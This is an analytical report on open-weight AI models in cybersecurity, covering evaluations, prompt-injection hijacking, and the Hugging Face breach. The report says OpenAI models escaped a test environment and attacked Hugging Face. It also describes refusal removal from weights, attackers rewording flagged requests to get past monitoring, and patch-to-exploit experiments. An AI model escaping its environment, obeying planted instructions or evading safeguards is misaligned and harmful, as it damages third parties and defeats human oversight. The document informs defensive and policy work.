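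CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows how to check a new installation. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers under its own control, using a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. The results matched, so CAISI could rule out serious errors in its set-up and a significant loss of performance from the compression. A response team could do the same and add problems from its own past incidents.

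The team has to repeat these checks with every update. Moving from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is relatively simple because the two models need the same hardware. But the team should keep the old version until the new one passes the checks, since better average scores do not guarantee better results on its own work.

### Trusting weights that others trained

A model can affect a network only through the software that runs it and the tools the harness provides. Some of that software may come from the model's developer. According to Discoverer, Kimi K2.6 requires a setting that lets the server run code supplied with the weights, and vLLM's command for Kimi K3 uses the same setting. The team should read this code before running it on a machine connected to anything important.

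The team cannot read the weights in the same way, so it has no direct way to check for a backdoor, which might make the model overlook certain flaws or write insecure code. Tests can put a limit on how often a model fails, but they are poor at finding hidden triggers. If the model fails on a share q of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

(1 − q)^n

A team that runs n tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 3/n of similar requests. For 1,000 tests, that is about 0.3%. But anyone planting a trigger in the model would choose one that testers are unlikely to use, so passing the tests is almost no evidence that the model has no trigger.

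Publishers provide little help with this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists as undisclosed both the amount of training data and how Moonshot AI collected it.

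Insecure code is a problem even if nobody planted the flaws. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge mostly used American closed models, and their repairs still needed a programmer's review. That review may also catch deliberate sabotage, although a careful saboteur would make the weakness look like an ordinary mistake.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that such patterns appear to be in the weights, so running the model locally does not remove them. These narratives matter little when the model is looking for memory errors, but they could matter if a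 response team asks it who was behind an attack.

### Hijacking by hostile text

An AI agent may treat instructions hidden in an email or document as if they came from its user, which researchers call agent hijacking. Security teams are particularly exposed to this because attackers wrote much of what they read. An intruder who expects the response team to use an AI agent could leave instructions for it in the affected files.

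In the 2025 tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. The US government had an interest in the test results: NIST's announcement quotes the commerce secretary describing them as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

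The results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were much more favourable. For each model, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tested it with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to create new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, though this test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task. CAISI had criticised DeepSeek's models, so the fact that it found another Chinese model fairly resistant makes political bias a less likely explanation for CAISI's findings.

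F5, which sells security products, rated GLM-5.2 less favourably than CAISI did. On F5's July index of resistance to manipulation, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 scored 81.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. The index also covers jailbreaks, in which users themselves persuade a model to break its rules. That may explain part of the disagreement, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks as well. A team choosing a model should therefore test it in the harness it plans to use rather than rely on either ranking.

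No test can show that hijacking is impossible. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

Open weights make this problem worse in one respect, because an attacker who knows which model a team uses can practise on an identical copy without anyone noticing. But unlike an API customer, the team can run the model without an internet connection, so a hijacked agent has no direct way to send data out. If the agent also has no passwords and needs a person's approval to change anything, a successful hijack should do limited damage.

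### Staff

A team that can afford the machines may still lack the staff to run them. It needs engineers to maintain the servers and the harness, and security analysts who can tell a real flaw from a convincing false alarm. If one engineer must always be on duty, covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Five engineers at $100,000 a year each would cost slightly more than the B300 server.

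CFG reports that the EU has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for every advanced AI engineering vacancy. This figure covers people who can develop leading models, and the skills needed to run an existing model are less rare. But public bodies recruit from the same market as private companies, often at lower salaries, so their shortage may well be worse. CFG also notes that closed models come with deployment and safety tools that users of open weights must build themselves or assemble from several suppliers. A small agency that runs its own model to avoid a laboratory's API may spend more on staff than on hardware.

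Capacity also appears to be a problem for governments. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarises a June 2026 workshop, found a significant gap between many countries' plans for independent AI and their ability to carry them out. Many projects lacked clear funding and technical expertise. The memo covers AI projects in general and does not count vacancies in cyber agencies, but those agencies need many of the same people.

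More computing power does not remove the work of checking and installing repairs, and can add to it. If the scan of 2,000 programs produced one repair per program, checking them at the rate the experts checked Claude Code's would take about 38 person-weeks. The maintainers would then have to install them.

### Shared computers and regional teams

Countries could share machines and staff. The EU's supercomputing programme already operates 19 AI Factories, public centres that provide computing power for AI, and CFG proposes giving preference to applicants who plan to use open-source approaches. Such centres suit software scans, which can wait in a queue for a few days. Incident response is more urgent, so a shared centre would need an agreement that lets response teams interrupt other users' work.

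A regional team would save the most on staff. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes about five people, so five small countries would need about 25 engineers to maintain separate systems but only five to maintain a shared one. Each country would still need analysts who know its own networks and can persuade a hospital or power company to install a fix.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing a tool across a region. A regional team that scans a member country's government systems learns about flaws that the country has not yet fixed, and its neighbours may not be entirely trustworthy. If the whole region were attacked, every member would also want the shared machines at once, so the countries would have to agree in advance whose hospitals get priority.

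Stanford FSI describes a more ambitious idea, in which middle powers pool their purchasing power to build a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, separate from the American and Chinese ones. According to the memo, such a coalition would need common standards for buying and using AI, and Washington might see it as a threat and offer members separate deals. A regional security team needs much less agreement, since a few neighbouring countries could start with one rented server and use it only on open-source code they all depend on. Each country could keep its secret code at home and examine it with a smaller model, like the one SRLabs ran on a laptop.

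## What states and institutions have built so far

Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a defender that needed a model it controlled. Most other institutions have announced partnerships or trials, which are weak evidence that anyone has a working tool.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The breach began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could develop exploits, for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. The models escaped the test environment to look for the answers in Hugging Face's database. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July; both are probably right. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes how the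 models first gained a foothold on other parties' infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that already used a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. The company's final timeline lists 17,600 actions, with the successful ones scattered among a majority that failed. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing the intruder's actions by hand was impractical.

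Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms that closed models refused to help. The team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. The disclosure did not name the providers. Forlini reports that the company's second account identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

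The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Agents using the model read the whole log, rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face published its account of using GLM-5.2 as an investigation tool 30 days after Z.ai released the model.

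Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 also helped to stop the attack. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* relays an interview in which Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the team contained the attack "very quickly using this model". In its written disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and lists the containment steps separately. The disclosure is more detailed, so it is probably more reliable.

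The analysis also left some questions open. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered code from OpenAI's test looked just like real malicious software.

Hugging Face has an interest in this story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed American restrictions on them, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). But OpenAI (2026), which had no reason to advertise a competitor's model, confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. Lee also co-wrote a longer post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it would do the forensic work, and none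 of this evidence shows that it does that work better than Claude.

Vetting in advance might have prevented the refusals. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which opened in October, covers incident response, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme after the breach. But a company that applies during an attack could wait two days for a decision even if Anthropic meets its target, and this attack lasted about four and a half days. A company with an approved account would still be sending the log to the model's developer. Lee concludes that the fallback has to be a tested model rather than an exception process.

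Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Few victims of an attack could have switched models so quickly. Hugging Face already had AI chips, engineers who run models every day, and software for analysing alerts. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for organisations without such hardware. Hugging Face described results only for GLM-5.2, so we can't tell from this breach whether a smaller model would be enough.

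### Mistral's work for European banks

The French AI company Mistral had been helping banks find software flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Paypers reports that Mistral then began developing a version it could supply more widely, while most European banks still had no access to Mythos.

BNP Paribas, a large French bank, became the best-known partner. It had signed a three-year agreement with Mistral in February 2026 that covered the company's models in general. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* called the bank's involvement the most concrete sign yet that European banks would fund an alternative. It added that nobody had independently demonstrated what the security model could do.

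BNP Paribas's clearest evidence of a working system comes from customer service rather than security. The bank says that its online bank, Hello bank!, has offered a generative AI assistant to more than one million customers since January 2026. The assistant identifies what customers want and directs them to the right service. Running it shows that the bank can put Mistral's models into daily use, but a customer service mistake is usually easier to notice and correct than a missed flaw in a payment system.

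Mistral presented its Large 4 model in early October and had governments and companies test it. On 29 October, it published the weights of an improved version. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral designed the model to help organisations find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the company considers it its most capable open model for security work. According to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), Mistral also claims the model has advanced cyber-defence capabilities. These are the supplier's own claims, and CNA does not name the governments that tested the model.

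Mistral's Large 4 came out 205 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. European banks that only wanted a strong model on their own servers could have downloaded GLM-5.3 two months earlier. But Mistral is a European supplier, which probably matters to a bank that has to explain its choice to regulators.

On the day of the release, Orange Cyberdefense, the security division of the French telecom group Orange, announced that it would use a version of Large 4 adapted for security. CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model* reports that Orange will run its models on computers in Europe and begin with a few services for companies and public bodies. It will first use the model to test customers' defences and speed up breach investigations. The plan is closer to daily use than the bank project, since Orange has named the services it wants to improve. But the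 rollout had only begun, and CNA reports no results.

Orange's customers depend on Orange, as they would on any security vendor, and Orange may depend on Mistral for the adapted model. Telecompaper's *Orange Cyberdefense to detect security vulnerabilities with Mistral's latest AI model* describes Orange as having "early access" to it, which suggests that Mistral had not released that version to everyone. If the partnership ended, Orange could still use the public weights of Large 4, but it might have to repeat some of the security training.

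### Institutions that used American models

Other institutions got a security model sooner by asking an American laboratory. Three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos while Mistral was still in talks with European banks. According to Semafor, the Japanese banks got it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Diplomacy may therefore have helped them more than a formal application would have.

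The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had given several large European firms access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model. These firms therefore had an alternative to Anthropic's model from another American laboratory more than five months before Mistral published its open-weight Large 4.

The speed of this route depends on who is asking. The Next Web reports that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, backed the European Commission's request for Mythos, and that Anthropic resisted because it considered wider distribution dangerous. The central bank's support evidently did not settle the matter quickly. An institution can also use both routes. Hugging Face now runs an open-weight model for sensitive data and uses a closed one for harder work that it can safely send outside.

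### Why armed forces want their own copy

Armed forces have the same reasons as hospitals to keep data in their own systems, but a leak could do far more damage. A military that asks an outside company to scan its code may reveal how its weapons and communications work and what flaws it has not yet fixed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made this argument to the French National Assembly in May, saying "You can’t have the French military’s source code scanned by Mythos" because the dependency would be irreparable.

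Mensch has a commercial interest in stressing this risk because he sells the alternative, but the risk is real. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. A developer could avoid this by installing a closed model inside a government's isolated network. But the government would then need the developer's help with every new version, and an American developer would have to comply with American export law.

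A military can also retrain a downloaded model on secret material, such as the manuals for its own equipment, without showing that material to the developer.

The third attraction is freedom from the supplier's rules. After finding that people had misused Claude for weapons development, Anthropic added filters that block such requests. The company acknowledges in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that these filters will make mistakes, because weapons engineers and civilian engineers need many of the same skills. The filters may therefore block a defence ministry's request for help improving a drone, even if its purpose is lawful. No such filter applies to an open-weight model on the ministry's own servers.

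The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's Llama models, against the terms of their licence, does not establish that a finished system entered service.

Some government bodies and defence companies work directly with an open-weight developer. *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals* reports that Mistral is developing specialised models with Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, including for cybersecurity, and is working with the German defence company Helsing. The article does not report that either partner has put a model into service.

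### Tests of intelligence and weapons work

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether AI models can do two kinds of work that have usually required scarce experts. The first was intelligence targeting, which means identifying and locating people. The second was writing software that controls small drones, which Anthropic tested only in simulation. Anthropic compared several Claude models with open-weight models from China, mainly Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sonnet 5 was the weakest Claude model tested.

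| Test | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median error in locating a photo | 384 km | 385 km | 181 km | 47 km | 37 km |
| Photos located to within 1 km | 9.9% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Median error in locating a person's home from their posts | 31.3 km | 26.4 km | 21.7 km | 20.9 km | 20.1 km |
| Simulated drone launches that hit a vehicle | 0.7% | 1.6% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
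| Simulated flights with a median miss of 5 m or less, slowly moving target | Under 50% | 53% | 76% | 69% | 77% |

In its summary, Anthropic describes open-weight models as "typically between Sonnet and Mythos-class models in performance", but their relative performance differs greatly between intelligence work and drone software.

Kimi K3 was close to the best models on much of the intelligence work. In one test, models had to decide which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones. Kimi K3 was also comparable to Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting people by how relevant they were likely to be to an investigation.

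When the models in the table estimated where people live from their posts, their median errors differed by at most 12 km. Always guessing New York City would have given a median error of 727 km. GLM-5.2, the older open-weight model, had a median error of 31.0 km, almost the same as Sonnet 5's. An intelligence service could therefore use a downloaded model for this task and lose little accuracy compared with Mythos.

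The photo results are more mixed. Kimi K3 had the same median error as Sonnet 5 but located nearly as many photos to within 1 km as Opus 5 did. Its median error fell between those of expert and casual players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken. The comparison with people is rough because the players had different pictures and could look around the scene.

Speed may matter more to an intelligence service than small differences in accuracy. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 2.5 hours just to read the material in a typical account-matching case, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic does not give a comparable time for Kimi K3, but any model that works at a similar speed could examine data that a service holds but has never had enough analysts to read.

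Kimi K3 did much worse at writing drone software. Each model had 540 simulated launches against a vehicle, across nine levels of difficulty. Kimi K3's software hit the vehicle about nine times, Sonnet 5's about four times and Opus 5's 108 times. Even against a parked, brightly coloured car, Kimi K3's hit rate was only 15%, compared with 80% for Opus 5.

In another test, the drone had to reach its destination while satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. Kimi K3's software flew well with a clean signal, but with any interference it ended more than 100 metres from the destination. Opus 5 typically came within 15 to 20 metres when the signal dropped out but gave no false positions. No model succeeded at the hardest level. Kimi K3 was roughly at Sonnet 5's level on two of the three drone tasks and clearly better only at dropping a payload.

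Anthropic regards these results as a minimum, because the models worked without internet access or an engineer to correct their mistakes. A state could supply engineers and retrain Kimi K3 on its own flight data. The open-weight results are also slightly out of date, because Kimi K3 was the newest open-weight model Anthropic tested, and Z.ai was expected to release the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks before Anthropic published.

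But succeeding in a simulation is much easier than building a working weapon. The simulated camera images were far simpler than real ones, and a military would still need materials, factories and test flights. Many armed forces also have less to gain than the scores suggest. Ukrainian drones already use onboard software to fly the last few hundred metres after an operator has chosen the target. A state that can buy or build such software has little use for a downloaded model that writes a worse version. Anthropic expects the main effects to be on small groups without experts and states short of analysts or engineers.

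Anthropic has the same commercial interest in its drone tests as in its tests of GLM-5.3, and it argues in the same publication for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips. The drone results give that argument little support, because Kimi K3 failed at most of the work. They also show only what the model can do, not whether any army or intelligence service has adopted it.

### From download to daily use

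The two organisations that had gone furthest, Hugging Face and Orange Cyberdefense, are companies with technical staff. Hugging Face had its own servers and an urgent need, and Orange Cyberdefense is a security business that had €1.3 billion in revenue in 2025. Governments had a smaller role. Some tested Large 4 for Mistral, and European authorities spent much of the spring asking American laboratories for access. This fits the fact that such tools are hardest to run for an agency with no engineers to spare.

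The public evidence is incomplete, however, because the most sensitive users have good reasons not to disclose what they use. A bank that names its open-weight model tells attackers which one to practise on, and an intelligence service has even less reason to describe its tools. Banks can be equally discreet about closed models. heise online's *European answer to Mythos* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed whether European banks received direct access to Mythos.

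Companies that speak publicly often have something to sell. Hugging Face benefits when people trust open models, and Mistral and Orange are looking for customers. Their successful projects are therefore easier to find than a ministry's, and failed projects are hard to find anywhere.

Published cases of misuse have a different bias, because they will overrepresent closed models even if states use open-weight models just as much. Anthropic could discover that people were using Claude for surveillance and weapons development because their requests passed through its servers. Neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai can see what happens on an isolated military network that runs a copy of its model.

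A ministry that installed GLM-5.3 and relies on it every day may look the same from outside as one that gave up on it after a week. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore poor evidence that states have not adopted these models, especially for intelligence work, where Kimi K3 did well. It also does not support the claim that downloads have already given many countries a working tool.

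## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker and a hospital can download the same open-weight model on the same day. The attacker needs one flaw that works against one target, while the hospital needs someone to find the flaws in its software, repair them without breaking anything, and install the repairs on every machine. A model can help find and repair flaws, but it helps much less with installing the repairs.

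### Finding, repairing and installing

Defenders have some advantages besides access to their own source code. A hospital can test its own network openly and with real passwords, while an intruder has to avoid setting off alarms. The defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI selected could also use the strongest closed models months before anyone could download an equivalent.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped the browser maker find 22 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 more fixes in Firefox 150. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025. These counts overstate the danger, since only three of the 271 flaws warranted their own entries in the public catalogue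 of vulnerabilities. Most of the other fixes addressed less severe flaws or added extra hardening.

Mozilla thinks defenders can now win "decisively". When only human experts could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while the defender had to search everything. If a machine can find every flaw that a human can, the defender can search everything. This argument works only if the supply of flaws is limited and the defender repairs them faster than new ones appear. Mozilla is unusually well placed to do that because it has its own security specialists and controls its product.

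Most institutions depend on others to write patches and are slow to install them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often have to test that a patch won't crash their systems, and that many patches require downtime. Most attacks therefore use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet.

### The preparation window

OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the time defenders have before a new closed model's capabilities become widely available to attackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

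A toy model shows how much the window could be worth. Suppose a new closed model reveals a fixed stock of flaws on the day it comes out. Defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, and attackers can't find any of them until an equivalent open-weight model appears t months later. The share still open to attackers on that day is

share left = (1/2)^(t/2)

With the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured, 25% of the flaws remain at the short end and about 9% at the long end. The result depends heavily on how fast defenders work:

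| Toy assumption | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders repair half every two months | 25% | 9% |
| Defenders repair half every six months | 63% | 45% |
| Half every two months, but one machine in ten never gets an update | 33% | 18% |

Everything in this model except the lag is invented. It also leaves out a good deal, including the new flaws programmers keep writing, the old ones defenders miss, and the attackers who can get a closed AI model and so don't have to wait. The percentages also make defenders look safer than they are. If the first partners in Project Glasswing had repaired their 10,000 serious flaws at the faster rate, about 880 would still have been open after seven months, and an attacker might need only one of them.

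### The patch gap and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Fixing a flaw can also show attackers where it is. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public code and being installed on users' machines. Firefox has this gap because Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships the version that contains them. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention.

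Closed models had already made this disguise less useful. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also produced 8 full exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. According to Axios, the slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours.

In October, Epoch AI repeated the Firefox part of this work with an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The set-up, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), imitated an unsophisticated attacker with little money. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt and could use only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

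GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, so the $1,000 covers only repeating an attack with a set-up that already works. But part of the larger sum paid for a realistic offline environment, which a criminal attacking real users could do without.

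The published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions. GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, and Cornelißen reports that it rediscovered this flaw without help in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

This second flaw counts against Mozilla's optimism. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with closed models since February, and a downloadable model still found a flaw that Mozilla had either missed or added since. The repeated discovery is more encouraging, because if the same model keeps finding the same flaw, a defender who runs that model first will probably find it too. Any browser maker can afford the $1,000 per release.

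Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. An Anthropic test reported by Kumari supports their caution. In it, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a Chrome exploit from two known flaws. It took eight hours, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic had given the model public information about the flaws, while Epoch AI's model had to work out which fixes mattered, and for Chrome that may be harder than building the exploit.

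Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after a release may not reach users for up to seven days, so an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to turn it into an exploit has roughly five to six and a half days left to use it. The attacker has longer against users who install the update late. Cornelißen notes that Epoch AI worries most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

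Epoch AI recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shortening the wait, and not publishing fixes together if attackers could combine the flaws. Secrecy is hard for open-source projects, which normally review changes in public, and it may not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before any public patch existed, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

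Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. But their experiment shows that anyone who publishes a repair now has to assume that even attackers without access to Mythos can use it within days.

### Refusals and records

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 still performed most normal tasks after its refusals had been weakened. GLM-5.2 had few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive security and in biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security test. The same difference led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 during its own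 breach, so a refusal rate near zero can help defenders as well as attackers.

Using a closed model also leaves a record with its developer. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, considers this the main thing attackers escape by using open weights. In June, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker who tricked a closed model into helping still risked exposing his methods and targets afterwards. If the attacker instead runs GLM-5.2 on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere", nobody else sees the requests.

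Google has benefited from such records. An Iranian group posed as students to get help from its Gemini model, and revealed the addresses and encryption keys of the servers it used to control infected computers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025) reports that this let Google disrupt the group's campaign more widely. In the same report, a Chinese-linked group got past Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

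Monitoring has also failed badly. A hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often with vague requests that required little skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded the flagged requests and stressed that he was authorised to do the work. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the campaign from a copy of his working files, not from the laboratories' records.

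Uren concludes that a developer can't tell lawful testing from crime from the request alone. It has to know who is asking and why, which the vetting programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI try to establish. Stolen accounts also defeat this vetting, because the records lead to the account's owner instead of the thief. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts, run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on AI models, and resell the access.

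Hosted open-weight models could offer the same oversight as closed ones, but Epoch AI's experience suggests that they often don't. Its researchers ran GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and presented the work as a security exercise. None of the providers' safeguards reacted. A closed API therefore gives defenders a chance, though apparently a modest one, of catching an attacker. A private copy of an open-weight model gives them no such chance, although they can still detect the attack on their own networks.

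### Attacks on record

Attackers are using AI on real targets, but the public reports rarely establish that an open-weight model made the difference.

In an early case from the war in Ukraine, malicious software attributed to a Russian state-backed group used a model through Hugging Face's API to generate commands while it ran, according to Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025). Hugging Face mostly hosts open models, so the model was probably open-weight. Google thought the software was still in development.

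The clearest case from 2026 is a system called exploit_agent, which Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server and described in November. It turned newly released patches into working attacks and launched them with no human involved, the first time Google had seen this outside a laboratory. The server also held data stolen from victims. Help Net Security reports that the system was connected to several "frontier and local" models. The local ones were almost certainly open-weight, but Google did not say which model did which task.

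Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report of largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The attackers used models from Anthropic, Elon Musk's AI company and Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. They apparently tricked the models into treating the targets as harmless test environments. Here too, the attackers used both closed and open-weight models, and they didn't need private copies to get help.

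In other cases the public accounts don't identify the model. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that attackers used AI to develop exploits and choose targets in a mass attack on PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after its flaws became public. The FBI warned in November about ARTEX, an open-source harness for authorised test attacks that criminals had used against banks, hospitals and governments since at least August. Microsoft had linked it to attacks on hundreds of organisations. ARTEX is good evidence that published system designs help attackers as well as defenders, whichever model they use.

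Google figures reported by Help Net Security show that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no fix yet, reached 22 in August, up from a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only at the end of August, so they can't explain this increase. GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models could have contributed, as could closed ones.

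Google found that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic that make them easier to detect. But those traces help a hospital only if someone is watching its network.

Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed. A more careful attacker who ran open-weight models in private might not appear in any report.

### The disclosures of October 2026

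So many serious flaws became public in October that some security workers called the month "Black October". The most important were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password.

Researchers used closed models to find the flaws. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. Tom's Hardware reports that Calif, a security firm working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the exploitable flaw on 11 August, and that OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the second flaw with in-house models.

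Repairs took much longer than discovery because they required major changes to the language's core. The PHP Foundation released them on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's finding. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official repair. Details had leaked the day before the release, and attackers were already trying to use them. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and later millions, as The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports.

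Confirmed break-ins were far less common than attempts. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up the main disclosures after the month had ended:

| Problem | Repair or containment | What attackers had done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHP, two flaws | 21 October | Widespread attempts, the first on 17 October; took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a data-compression program | 21 October | Exploited it, according to the US cyber agency CISA; few public details |
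| Plex Media Server, four flaws | Early August | Installed programs that mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic |
| GitLab, flaw of the highest severity | 21 October | Nothing reported |
| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Made attempts, including against the Alpine Linux project |
| Signing keys at the certificate company eMudhra | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The researchers who reported the campaign saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The Plex case was an ordinary failure to install a fix, which had been available for more than two months when CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

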